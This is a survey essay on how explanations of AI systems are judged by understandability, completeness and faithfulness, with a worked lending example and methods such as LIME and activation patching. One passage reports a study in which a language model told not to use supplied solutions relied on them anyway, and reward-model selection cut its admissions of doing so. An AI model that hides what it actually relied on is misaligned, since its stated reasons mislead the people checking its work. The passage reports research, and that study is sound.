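# Judging Explanations of AI Systems by Understandability and Completeness, and How Readers' Knowledge Biases the Verdict

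## What it means for an explanation to be understandable and complete

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to describe, in terms people can use, how AI systems reach their outputs. These systems are usually machine-learning models, programs whose behavior depends on numbers (parameters) that training sets from data. An explanation of such a model may be a sentence, a short list of rules, a diagram of the model's internals, or an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Doctors, loan officers, regulators and the people a decision affects all have reasons to want an explanation. They also need to tell good explanations from bad ones, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

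The first difficulty in explaining an AI system is its size. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier of the time, which has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need more than 300 years to follow one classification. Any explanation that people can read has to leave out nearly all of this, and its value depends on what it keeps and who reads it.

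### The two standards

Gilpin and colleagues proposed judging explanations by two criteria. They call the first interpretability, but other authors use that word for the whole field, so understandability is a clearer name. It means how well a given reader can grasp the explanation, which depends on the user's "cognition, knowledge, and biases". The description must be simple enough for that reader and use terms they know, so a credit analyst may understand a text that an applicant can't.

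The second standard is completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way a system works. One explanation is more complete than another if it lets someone anticipate what the system will do "in more situations". Gilpin and colleagues write that a neural network always has a perfectly complete explanation, which is to reveal every mathematical operation and every parameter. Completeness is hard to combine with understandability, because people cannot easily read the most accurate descriptions, and the ones they read most easily often have little predictive power. An evaluator should therefore judge a method across the full range of detail, from its most understandable explanation to its most complete, rather than on a single explanation. This also addresses researcher Bernease Herman's warning that human judges favor simple descriptions and so push developers toward persuasion.

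Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers already have every parameter of the networks they train. Researchers also know all the elementary operations and can inspect any intermediate result. Yet Lillicrap and Kording report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how the processing works.

The definition of completeness leaves open who is predicting the model's behavior. Given the full list of weights, a computer can predict every output by running the model, but a person can predict almost nothing. Completeness could mean what an ideal interpreter with unlimited time could predict from the explanation, which depends only on the explanation and the model. It could also mean what an actual reader predicts, which depends on the reader's abilities and knowledge as well. An experiment that asks people to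 predict a model's behavior measures completeness in the second sense, so it cannot cleanly separate completeness from understandability.

How much the two standards conflict depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play, so an explanation of a perfect player can be both short and complete. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for the board game Go, and any short list leaves out much that would improve play.

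Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They replace understandability with length, on the ground that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read. An explanation counts as completely faithful only if a fixed program can recover from it the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Apart from small logarithmic terms, they prove that

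average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the true answers + a constant.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, so a good model has little of it. The complexity of an answer is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the input. The idea behind the inequality is that a completely faithful explanation supplies the model's probabilities, and given those probabilities, a code about as long as the surprise identifies the true answer. The explanation and the code together form a program for the answer, so their combined length must be at least the answer's complexity. When the answers are complex and the model is good, the explanation therefore has to be long.

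The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave open how much shorter a nearly faithful explanation would be, and they advise explaining the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application. No one can compute the complexity term in practice. Suzuki and Wang infer that it is large for language because small programs have long failed to write good text.

The constant depends on the interpreting program. An interpreter that already contained a copy of the model could recover everything from a single symbol, and the inequality would still hold only because the constant would include the model's length. Similarly, how much explanation a reader needs depends on their prior knowledge, meaning what they know or believe about the task, the subject or AI before seeing the explanation.

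### A lender's model

A small example shows how these standards can be measured by counting. One hundred people apply to a lender for loans. The lender's model approves applicants who have an income of at least 40 and debt under 10. It also approves anyone who has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not.

| Applicants | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
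| 40 | at least 40 | under 10 | no | approve |
| 15 | at least 40 | 10 or more | no | reject |
| 35 | below 40 | any | no | reject |
| 10 | below 40 | any | yes | approve |

The explanation "the model approves people with an income of at least 40 and rejects the rest" correctly predicts 75 of the 100 decisions. It is wrong about the 15 people with high debt and the 10 with guarantors. Adding the debt condition raises the total to 90, and the full rule predicts all 100. These three explanations, with one, two and three conditions to read, are points on the curve that Gilpin and colleagues have in mind.

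Another method might introduce the same conditions in a different order. "Approve those with a guarantor" predicts 60 decisions, "approve those with a guarantor or an income of at least 40" predicts 85, and the full rule again predicts 100. The curves show that the first method is better for every reader who stops early, a difference an evaluator would miss by comparing only the longest versions.

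These counts assume a reader who applies only the stated rule, but few people read that way. A loan officer who sees only the income rule may add a debt limit from experience and, with a lucky guess at the threshold, predict 90 decisions correctly, when the income rule alone predicts 75. A novice who does not know what a guarantor is may also predict 90 from the full rule. If an experimenter gave the short explanation to the officer and the full one to the novice, the two explanations would get the same score. The obvious correction is to measure uplift, which is a reader's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

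A score of 100 out of 100 does not prove perfect completeness either. The rule "approve if income is at least 40 and debt is under 10, or if income is below 40 and there is a guarantor" fits every applicant in the table. But it rejects a person with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and a guarantor, whom the model approves, and the table has no such applicant. The score also depends on how common each kind of applicant is. If 100 more people applied, all with low incomes and guarantors, the two-condition rule would fall from 90 percent correct to 45 percent, with no change in the model or the explanation.

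The phrase "more situations" is therefore vague until someone specifies which situations count. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to the inputs that the interpreter cares about, so testing an explanation on naturally occurring inputs may give a different result from testing it on deliberately altered ones. It also defines complexity relative to the reader, so an explanation is more complex the further its concepts are from the reader's own mental model.

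### Truth and coverage

Gilpin and colleagues' notion of completeness combines two properties that other authors separate: describing a system accurately, which is a matter of truth, and letting a reader anticipate its behavior in more situations, which is largely a matter of coverage. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, had already borrowed two terms from logic for this distinction. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of the system. Presenting a weighted sum as a set of simple rules sacrifices soundness, while presenting only part of the reasoning sacrifices completeness in this narrower sense. Coverage is a less confusing name for the narrower sense.

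*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) treats soundness and coverage as the two halves of fidelity and suggests a separate measure for each. An evaluator can measure soundness by comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's, and coverage by calculating the share of cases to which the explanation applies. In the lender example, "the model approves everyone who has a guarantor" is perfectly sound but covers only 10 applicants in 100. The bare income rule covers all 100 but is wrong about 25 of them. Counting correct predictions gives the guarantor rule 10 and the income rule 75, but doesn't show that only the income rule misleads anyone.

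An omission can also make an explanation false, depending on what the reader assumes. "The model approves people with an income of at least 40 and debt under 10" is true of all 40 applicants it covers. But if the reader takes it to mean that the model approves no one else, it is false about the ten applicants with guarantors, whom the model also approves.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the effects of varying soundness and coverage separately. They built a music recommender and gave 17 people without a computing background up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the 100 decision trees the program used, while the least sound replaced them with a single tree that used one feature. Explanations with greater coverage added an overview of the algorithm and the program's confidence, and listed more of the similar listeners behind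 each choice. The researchers scored each participant by the number of correct minus incorrect statements they made about how the recommender worked.

The researchers had expected the middling version to strike the best balance. Instead, people with the soundest and fullest explanations got three of the top four scores, while those with sound but partial explanations were among the worst. Each version had only four or five participants, so this is only weak evidence against the assumption that a fuller explanation is always harder to understand. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), however, cites a user study in which people were less likely to understand the charts of SHAP, a widely used attribution method, than simpler displays. It argues that an incomplete picture can be more useful if its readers understand it properly. A two-stage recommender is also far simpler to describe than a modern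 neural network, so a conflict between completeness and understandability that is absent for the recommender may well appear for the network. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) still lists this trade-off as one of two fundamental tensions in explaining AI.

Participants in the music study could not tell soundness from completeness. Kulesza and colleagues asked them to rate each on a 21-point scale, and the two ratings differed by an average of 1.5 points. People given complete but unsound explanations and people given sound but incomplete ones both rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although the sheet listing its inputs was complete. They seem to have relied on their own ideas about what matters in a song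 instead of the sheet.

Researchers use terms such as interpretability and understandability inconsistently, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to score explanations without human subjects. Its own scheme has seven criteria and separates fidelity from coverage, but coverage means only that a method produces some explanation for every case.

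"Completeness" has another technical meaning for attributions, which is that the scores add up to the model's output or to the difference between that output and a baseline. An attribution can meet this condition for one loan applicant and still give the reader no information about the next. *Position* (2026) reviews these uses and instead calls an explanation complete when it covers enough of the model's behavior for its intended purpose. By that definition, the two-condition rule might be complete enough for a branch whose applicants never have guarantors.

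### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

An explanation is faithful when it agrees with what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Other researchers measure plausibility by how closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give themselves. If a lender's model never uses payment history, the explanation "The model rejected you because of missed payments" would satisfy many applicants but be wholly unfaithful. In the worst case Jacovi and Goldberg imagine, a judge receives a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

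Faithfulness is close to completeness but not the same. The alternative lending rule above reproduces all 100 decisions, so it does well on anticipating behavior, but it checks for a low income, which the model does not do. Many authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg report that others use it more narrowly, to mean how accurately an explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a rule list, reproduces the model's decisions. The alternative rule scores perfectly on that measure.

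Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human opinion about an explanation's quality measures its plausibility. This argument is persuasive for models that nobody can read, but less so when an evaluator has built a small model around a known rule and can compare the explanation with that rule. Because every explanation is an approximation, Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to remain out of reach. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and find the models, tasks, and regions of the input for which an explanation is faithful enough to use. Suzuki and Wang's theorem gives that request a firmer basis.

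Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives a strict version, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is too limited for this to matter much with large models. By this standard, no type of model is inherently understandable, and a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

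Most experiments require less than a full calculation. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In the lender example, the reader would predict the model's decision for an applicant with income 50, debt 20 and no guarantor. In counterfactual simulation, the reader reasons about changes to the input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a task in which the reader sees an input and its output and works out what would have to change to produce a different output. In a common variant, the experimenter makes the change and the reader predicts the result. For example, the reader is told that the model rejected this applicant and predicts its decision if the debt falls to 5. The variant is easier to score because each question has one right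 answer, whereas the original task often has several. Here, either a smaller debt or a guarantor would change the decision.

### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also supplied the usual classification of tests, based on who takes part and what task they do. Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on real tasks. Loan officers at the lender would review actual decisions with and without explanations, and the researcher would count how many errors or cases of discrimination they found. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim add how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. Such tests are slow and expensive, but they give the strongest evidence that an explanation works for its intended purpose. The test should include the officers' prior knowledge because they will have the same knowledge when the lender uses the system.

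Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. The experimenter may show subjects pairs of explanations and ask which is better, or may use forward or counterfactual simulation. Subjects may prefer an explanation only because it is plausible, whereas simulation has them make predictions that can be checked against the model. Lay subjects also know different things from the eventual users, so results from members of the public judging invented loan applications may not apply to loan officers.

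Functionally-grounded evaluation measures an explanation's quality without human subjects, using a formal proxy such as the depth of a decision tree, the number of conditions in a rule, or the share of decisions that the rule reproduces. The scores of 75, 90 and 100 in the lender example are of this kind. Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, and readers' beliefs cannot affect them. Choosing a proxy still involves an assumption about readers. Counting conditions to measure difficulty, for example, assumes that "has a guarantor" and "has debt under 10" are equally easy for everyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such proxies mainly for types of model that earlier experiments with people have validated, or where a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

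Some explanations do not fit this last kind of test well. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that people learn about a model by conversing with it, and concedes that this approach may sacrifice completeness and is hard to evaluate without a human in the exchange. The explanation depends partly on what the reader asks, so a different reader would have received a different one.

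## The argument that human judges reward persuasive explanations

People who judge an explanation bring their own ideas about how the system ought to work. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) argued that these ideas can lead researchers toward explanations that persuade people but describe the model less accurately. In this short position paper, Herman warned that tests with people might reward such explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for more rigorous testing of explanations the same year.

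Herman starts from the premise that users better understand and trust models that match their expectations. If so, an explanation that matches those expectations will score higher in a study that measures understanding or trust. This does no harm when users are right about the model, because an explanation that fits their beliefs also fits the model. When users are wrong, a developer can raise the score by making the explanation fit their mistaken beliefs more closely. Beyond some point, Herman writes, evaluation metrics "will reward similarity to the faulty user model" even though the explanation has become more complex or less faithful.

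Suppose a loan officer is mistakenly sure that the lender's model checks how long applicants have held their jobs. The rule "approve if income is at least 40 and debt is under 10" correctly predicts 90 of the model's 100 decisions. A developer adds "and the applicant has held the same job for two years". If 10 of the 40 people the original rule approves changed jobs recently, the longer rule correctly predicts only 80 decisions. The officer may still rate the longer rule higher because it includes the check they expected.

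Herman attributes the premise to "studies" but cites none and offers no data. The premise resembles belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's beliefs rather than by its logical support. Later experiments on AI explanations have tested for this bias.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman calls the format of an explanation, such as a decision tree or a rule list, its "vehicle". A descriptive strategy produces the most faithful explanation that the vehicle allows, for example by minimizing the average squared difference between the explanation's predictions and the model's. A persuasive strategy sacrifices some faithfulness, often to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or characteristics.

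Herman links descriptive explanations to transparency and persuasive ones to trust and comprehension, and counts all three goals among the ethical reasons for explaining models, so "persuasive" is not a criticism here. One of the most common ways to make an explanation more persuasive is to shorten it.

The boundary between descriptive and persuasive explanations is less clear than the definitions suggest. Herman allows a vehicle to include a size limit, such as "decision trees of depth less than 10", and the most faithful tree within that limit is descriptive by definition. But Herman also treats cutting a large tree down to a readable size as persuasive, and both methods could produce the same tree. Whether that tree counts as descriptive or persuasive therefore depends on which alternatives the developer compares it with.

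The distinction also appears in research on language models. According to *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024), most work on attributions aims for descriptive explanations, while readers often interpret free-text explanations as persuasive.

### How the preference could spread

Expectations and expertise differ between users, so a researcher might notice their influence by testing several groups. Herman suggests that characteristics shared by all human users may also affect how well an explanation performs, and calls their influence "implicit human cognitive bias". Testing several groups would not reveal this influence, because it would be present in all of them.

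Publication could amplify the effect. Journals and conferences favor methods with top results, and researchers base new methods on published ones. If some methods scored well because they suited human preferences, methods based on them will have the same advantage, possibly without anyone knowing why. Developers are especially likely to miss the cause when they optimize a simple quantity such as length but have people evaluate the result, because people's scores also depend on many other things.

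The same bias affects a proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They imagined a large table of real tasks and explanation methods, with each cell recording how well a method worked on a task, and proposed using statistical analysis to uncover the hidden factors that make explanations useful. Herman replies that human preferences have already influenced which formats, applications and metrics researchers choose, so the analysis would reproduce that influence unless the table were balanced. This bias is less of a problem in fields such as machine translation, where the goal is to match human performance, than in explanation, which also has to match a model.

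The publication step depends on many studies with human judges, and these are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed human evaluations in only 128, or 0.7 percent. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation", so they must have missed some, but even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7 percent. Scores from human studies can hardly have decided which methods most researchers copied. Informal judgment may have had more influence. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence. Researchers who pick examples that look convincing are also acting as human judges, but nobody records their beliefs.

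Training a language model can involve a similar selection. Developers often use a reward model, a program that replaces the human judge and scores responses from their text alone. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a small language model math problems and their solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. It relied on them anyway. Replacing the relevant solution with an unrelated one cut its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points. The researchers then generated up to 16 responses per problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses in which the model admitted using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. This supports Herman's claim that selection by a judge who cannot see the model's workings favors presentable explanations. It does not test the premise about expectations, because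 the reward model was penalizing responses for admitting that a rule had been broken.

### Simple explanations and familiar ones

Herman's central concern is a bias toward whatever the user expects, which can favor a more complex explanation, as with the officer's longer rule. Herman also describes shortening as a common way to persuade, but Gilpin and colleagues cover only part of the argument when they summarize it as a warning about a bias toward simpler descriptions. An evaluator who worried only about simplicity could compare explanations of equal length and wrongly consider the problem solved.

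Some evidence goes against a general preference for simplicity. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, showed online workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that applied to similar numbers of cases. The workers made 1,002 judgments about which rule was more plausible. They preferred longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities, and showed no preference about traffic accidents or films. Some workers may have misread "and". When the researchers added test questions to screen for this, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms.

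Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short, preferring explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected that specialists might choose a larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. These findings fit Herman's version of the bias better than Gilpin and colleagues' summary. But the online workers were judging whether a rule seemed true of mushrooms or cities, so their choices don't show whether people would prefer an unfaithful explanation of a model.

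### User conviction

Herman gives one formula, for a trait called user conviction. This is how far a person or group trusts their own judgment over the explanation's, expressed as a number C between 0 and 1. If the developer knows what the user expects for each input, the term is

C × the sum, over all inputs, of (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)².

The term is meant to be part of an objective, the quantity that a developer's algorithm minimizes. Herman does not write out the rest of the objective, but one could, for example, add a squared faithfulness error, (model's output − explanation's prediction)². If the model puts one applicant's risk of default at 0.9 and the loan officer expects 0.3, the sum is smallest when the explanation predicts (0.9 + 0.3C) / (1 + C). This is an average of the two numbers, with a weight of 1 on the model's output and C on the officer's expectation.

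| C | Best-scoring prediction | Its penalty | Penalty for the faithful prediction, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

With any conviction above zero, a compromise rates higher than the faithful explanation. At C = 1, the highest-rated explanation gives a risk of 0.6, which is between the model's output and the officer's estimate. If the officer had also expected 0.9, the best prediction would be 0.9 for every value of C. Conviction measures how firmly people hold a view, whether or not it is right, so for a given mistake, the explanation moves furthest from the model for the most confident users.

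### Two remedies and their costs

Herman's first proposal is to build the faithful explanation before adapting it. For example, a developer might fit a 40-level decision tree to the model, then remove everything below level 10. Researchers can check the full tree against the model without human subjects, which is cheaper and prevents readers' beliefs from affecting the check. They can also measure how much faithfulness is lost in the adaptation.

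This approach has drawbacks that Herman does not list. The adaptation needs human readers, whose preferences can still influence it. Trimming a large tree may also give a less faithful result than searching directly for the best small one.

The other proposal is to include the relevant human traits explicitly in the objective, as with user conviction. In the example, anyone who reads the objective can see that C = 0.5 moved the explanation 0.2 away from the model. An ordinary rating study could cause the same shift without revealing it. Herman acknowledges several drawbacks. Any trait the developer leaves out still affects the result unseen, and the relevant traits may vary between applications. Finding out what users know is expensive and never complete. An objective that combines several goals is also harder for an algorithm to optimize.

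Ferreira and colleagues tried a different correction. They gave the reward model, which acted as the judge, information about whether the answer changed when the forbidden hint was missing. This reduced misleading explanations in their two test settings. Human judges could receive the same kind of evidence.

### When a simplified explanation is unethical

Herman asks when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade users, but leaves the question open. Gilpin and colleagues consider it "fundamentally unethical" to increase trust in a complex system by simplifying its description if users cannot understand the simplification's limits. They consider it worse to optimize the explanation to hide the system's undesirable attributes. Users could then draw dangerous conclusions through no fault of their own.

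By this standard, a lender may tell applicants that the model relies mainly on income, provided they can understand that the statement leaves out debt and guarantors. The lender would commit a more serious wrong if it tuned the explanation to hide the model's use of postcodes. Gilpin and colleagues do not explain how to check that users have understood the limits, but the obvious way is to test the users.

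*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats any pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. It argues that plausibility is an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. Persuasion is only one of many reasons people explain things, along with teaching, assigning blame and checking each other's reasoning.

Gilpin and colleagues are less strict when they turn to evaluation. For systems that generate their own explanations, they accept a match with user expectations as one possible test, but add that judging reasonableness alone can mislead. A strange explanation may come from a poor explainer or from a system that actually uses strange rules, and a sensible explanation may hide unreasonable rules.

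### The case for explanations fitted to the user

Assessing understandability requires a reader, and every reader has beliefs. Herman's staged approach allows for this by keeping human tests for the adaptation. Much adaptation is also harmless. For example, replacing "liabilities" with "debt" for an applicant leaves the rule's predictions unchanged, so the explanation can remain descriptive by Herman's definition.

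How far the argument applies depends on what people do in the test. An officer asked to rate the explanation may well prefer 0.6 to 0.9, but one who relied on the compromise to predict the model's output would be wrong by 0.3, and the error would appear in the score. Herman's premise covers both understanding and trust, but the danger is much greater for measures of trust.

The compromise might even leave some officers with a more accurate belief about the model. An officer with strong convictions might dismiss an explanation that gives 0.9 and continue to believe 0.3. If they would accept 0.6, the less faithful explanation would leave them closer to the truth. Whether people respond this way would need to be tested, and Herman's paper does not address it. A developer who relied on this argument would also have to correct the explanation later, or the officer would never learn what the model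 computes.

Plausibility and faithfulness may often rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations written by several language models, with larger models generally producing better explanations. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, scored plausibility. Such a correlation could also weaken once developers began selecting explanations for plausibility, which is what worries Herman.

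An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation and make better decisions, although the words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Such highlights might satisfy someone who only wants to know when to rely on the model, but they would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination.

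Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, make the fullest case for fitting explanations to users. They propose systems that answer "Why does this make sense?" for the people who must act on a recommendation, and leave explaining how the algorithm reached it to other tools. They observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted concrete examples tied to the patient and the task, and none asked how the algorithm worked. Meske and colleagues conclude that such systems should put "contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail" where this helps comprehension.

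They allow an explanation to be less complete for the user's sake, but not less faithful. When an explanation accompanies a model's decision, the system may omit secondary factors but must never assert a reason that the model did not use. Separately, the explanation must be factually true and agree with professional knowledge, and plausibility is not a substitute for either. The more serious the possible harm, the less the system may omit, and by default it should withhold claims that it cannot verify. Under these rules, an explanation could call the applicant's risk "high", but it could not lower the figure to 0.6 to please the officer.

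This position answers much of Herman's worry in principle, but the study was small, and Meske and colleagues have not tested their example screens on users. Nursing staff did not ask about the algorithm, but they may still need that information to work safely. The proposal also allows explanations that draw only on medical sources and are faithful to them rather than to a decision model. Such an explanation might be correct about why a dose is usually appropriate, but a nurse who took it for the reason behind a particular recommendation would still be misled.

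Developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by changing the model instead of the explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe work by Pazzani and others, who found that experts more readily accept rules in which each factor counts in the direction they expect. Pazzani and colleagues altered their learning program to produce such rules. A faithful explanation of the resulting model is then also plausible, although the model may be less accurate if the experts are wrong.

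## Checking an explanation against the model without human judges

Herman's first remedy was to build the most faithful explanation possible and check it against the model before adapting it for readers. Gilpin and colleagues list three ways to do this check without human judges. An evaluator can compare a simplified stand-in with the original model. If the explanation describes some property of the model, such as which inputs it is sensitive to, the evaluator can measure that property directly and compare the results. The evaluator can also train a model with a known bias and see whether the explanation reveals it. Gilpin and colleagues also list human evaluation, but Yang, Du and Hu (2019) argue in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that it cannot be the only standard. They cite a finding that people's satisfaction with explanations depended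 largely on their response time and had no clear relation to accuracy.

### Comparing a stand-in with the original

A stand-in is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a widely used method that builds a stand-in for a single decision. LIME first describes the input in terms that people can read, such as the words in a message or the patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes many altered copies by deleting random words or graying out random patches, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the words or patches to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The local error is the sum, over all the copies, of

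closeness weight × (model's output − stand-in's output)².

LIME searches for the stand-in model with the lowest sum of local error and complexity. If the stand-in is a weighted sum, its complexity can be the number of features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues rule out any stand-in that uses more than a set number of features, K.

In this example, an applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor applies to the lender. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Changing the income, the debt, both or neither gives four versions of this applicant. The original has an assumed closeness weight of 1, each version with one change has 0.5, and the version with two changes has 0.25.

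| Features allowed (K) | Best stand-in | Its output for the original applicant | Local error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 for high income | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 for high income, plus 0.4 for low debt | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the trade-off between length and accuracy. The error never reaches zero here because the model requires both conditions at once, which no weighted sum can express. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may be so nonlinear around an input that no explanation of this form is faithful. The readable terms also limit what can be explained. For example, no list of present and absent patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME can at least estimate its local error and report it to the user.

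The result also depends on how the versions are weighted by their closeness to the original. If all four had equal weight, the best two-feature stand-in would give 0.33 to each condition instead of 0.4, even though the model would be the same. LIME makes its copies of a text only by removing words, so a stand-in's low error on those copies is no evidence of what the model does when a new word appears.

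Other stand-ins imitate the whole model. Gilpin and colleagues describe DeepRED, a method that converts a neural network into a decision tree that closely imitates the network but can be very large. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers mainly judge such stand-ins by how much worse they perform than the original. This can mislead, because two models that are each right about 90 of 100 cases may disagree about 20 of them. Comparing their outputs case by case reveals these disagreements.

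### Hiding parts of the input

An importance map marks the regions of an image that most affect a model's output. The map does not predict the output, so an evaluator cannot score it by how closely it matches the model's predictions, as they would a stand-in model. Gilpin and colleagues describe comparing the map with a brute-force measurement of the model's sensitivity instead. The evaluator covers one portion of the image, runs the model again and records how much the output changes, then does the same for every other portion. The best mapping method is the one whose maps correlate most closely with these measurements.

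With a grid of 14 by 14 squares, the measurement takes 197 runs of the model, including one on the uncovered image. Many mapping methods instead use gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Gradients are much faster to compute but can miss important information passing through the network, so the slower measurement is a useful check.

Hiding one part of the input at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an applicant has a high income, low debt and a guarantor. Hiding any one of these facts doesn't change the model's approval, because the other two are enough. A map that gave all three facts an importance of zero would match this brute-force measurement, even though the model would reject the applicant if all three were hidden.

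Tests that hide several parts together can catch this error. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes two common tests for explanations that highlight words in a text. In a comprehensiveness test, the evaluator removes the highlighted words, and the model's confidence in its answer should fall. In a sufficiency test, the evaluator keeps only the highlighted words, and the answer should stay the same. For this applicant, highlighting only the guarantor passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, while highlighting all three facts passes both.

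Sun points out that removing words may produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives, or take away context it needs. The model's confidence may then fall because the text is strange, even if its original prediction was not based on the highlighted words.

### Planting a bias

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most models, but researchers can build models for which they know part of it and test explanations against that part. Gilpin and colleagues describe such a test for concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal values that correspond to concepts people recognize.

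The researchers put a caption naming a class on each training image. They trained several versions of the same network on datasets that differed in how often the caption was correct. A network could learn to classify the images from the picture, the caption or both. They then used specially made test images to find out which networks depended on the captions. If the method is faithful, the caption vector should be highly active in those networks and much less active in the others.

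The separate test of behavior is necessary because a network trained with perfectly reliable captions might still have learned to use the pictures. But the researchers knew to look for captions, so passing the test is good evidence that the method can confirm a suspected bias, and weaker evidence that it would help anyone find an unexpected one.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test, in which AI agents carried out a whole investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the autoencoders' explanations did better than agents using baseline methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

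These explanations come from two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into a written description. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The reconstruction checks completeness, similar to the fixed program in Suzuki and Wang's theorem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, though, that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful. An accurate reconstruction means that the text contains enough information for the second copy, but a person might read the same text differently.

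### Replacing everything outside the explanation

Some explanations name the internal parts of a network that produce a behavior. To find these parts, researchers often use activation patching, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes step by step. They run the model on an input that produces the behavior and on a similar input that does not. They then repeat the second run with one internal value copied from the first, and measure how much of the behavior returns. If the behavior scores 4 in the first run, 0 in the second and 3 after the value is copied, the copied value has restored 75 percent of the behavior.

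Patching identifies parts of a model that matter to a behavior, and a completeness test checks whether those parts are enough to produce it. The evaluator keeps the parts named in the explanation unchanged and replaces the values of all other parts with values from a baseline, such as the ones they take on other inputs. If the behavior persists, the explanation is approximately complete for that behavior and that baseline. It may not be the only such explanation, because a network can contain several mechanisms that produce the same result. The replacements may also have changed behaviors that the evaluator did not measure.

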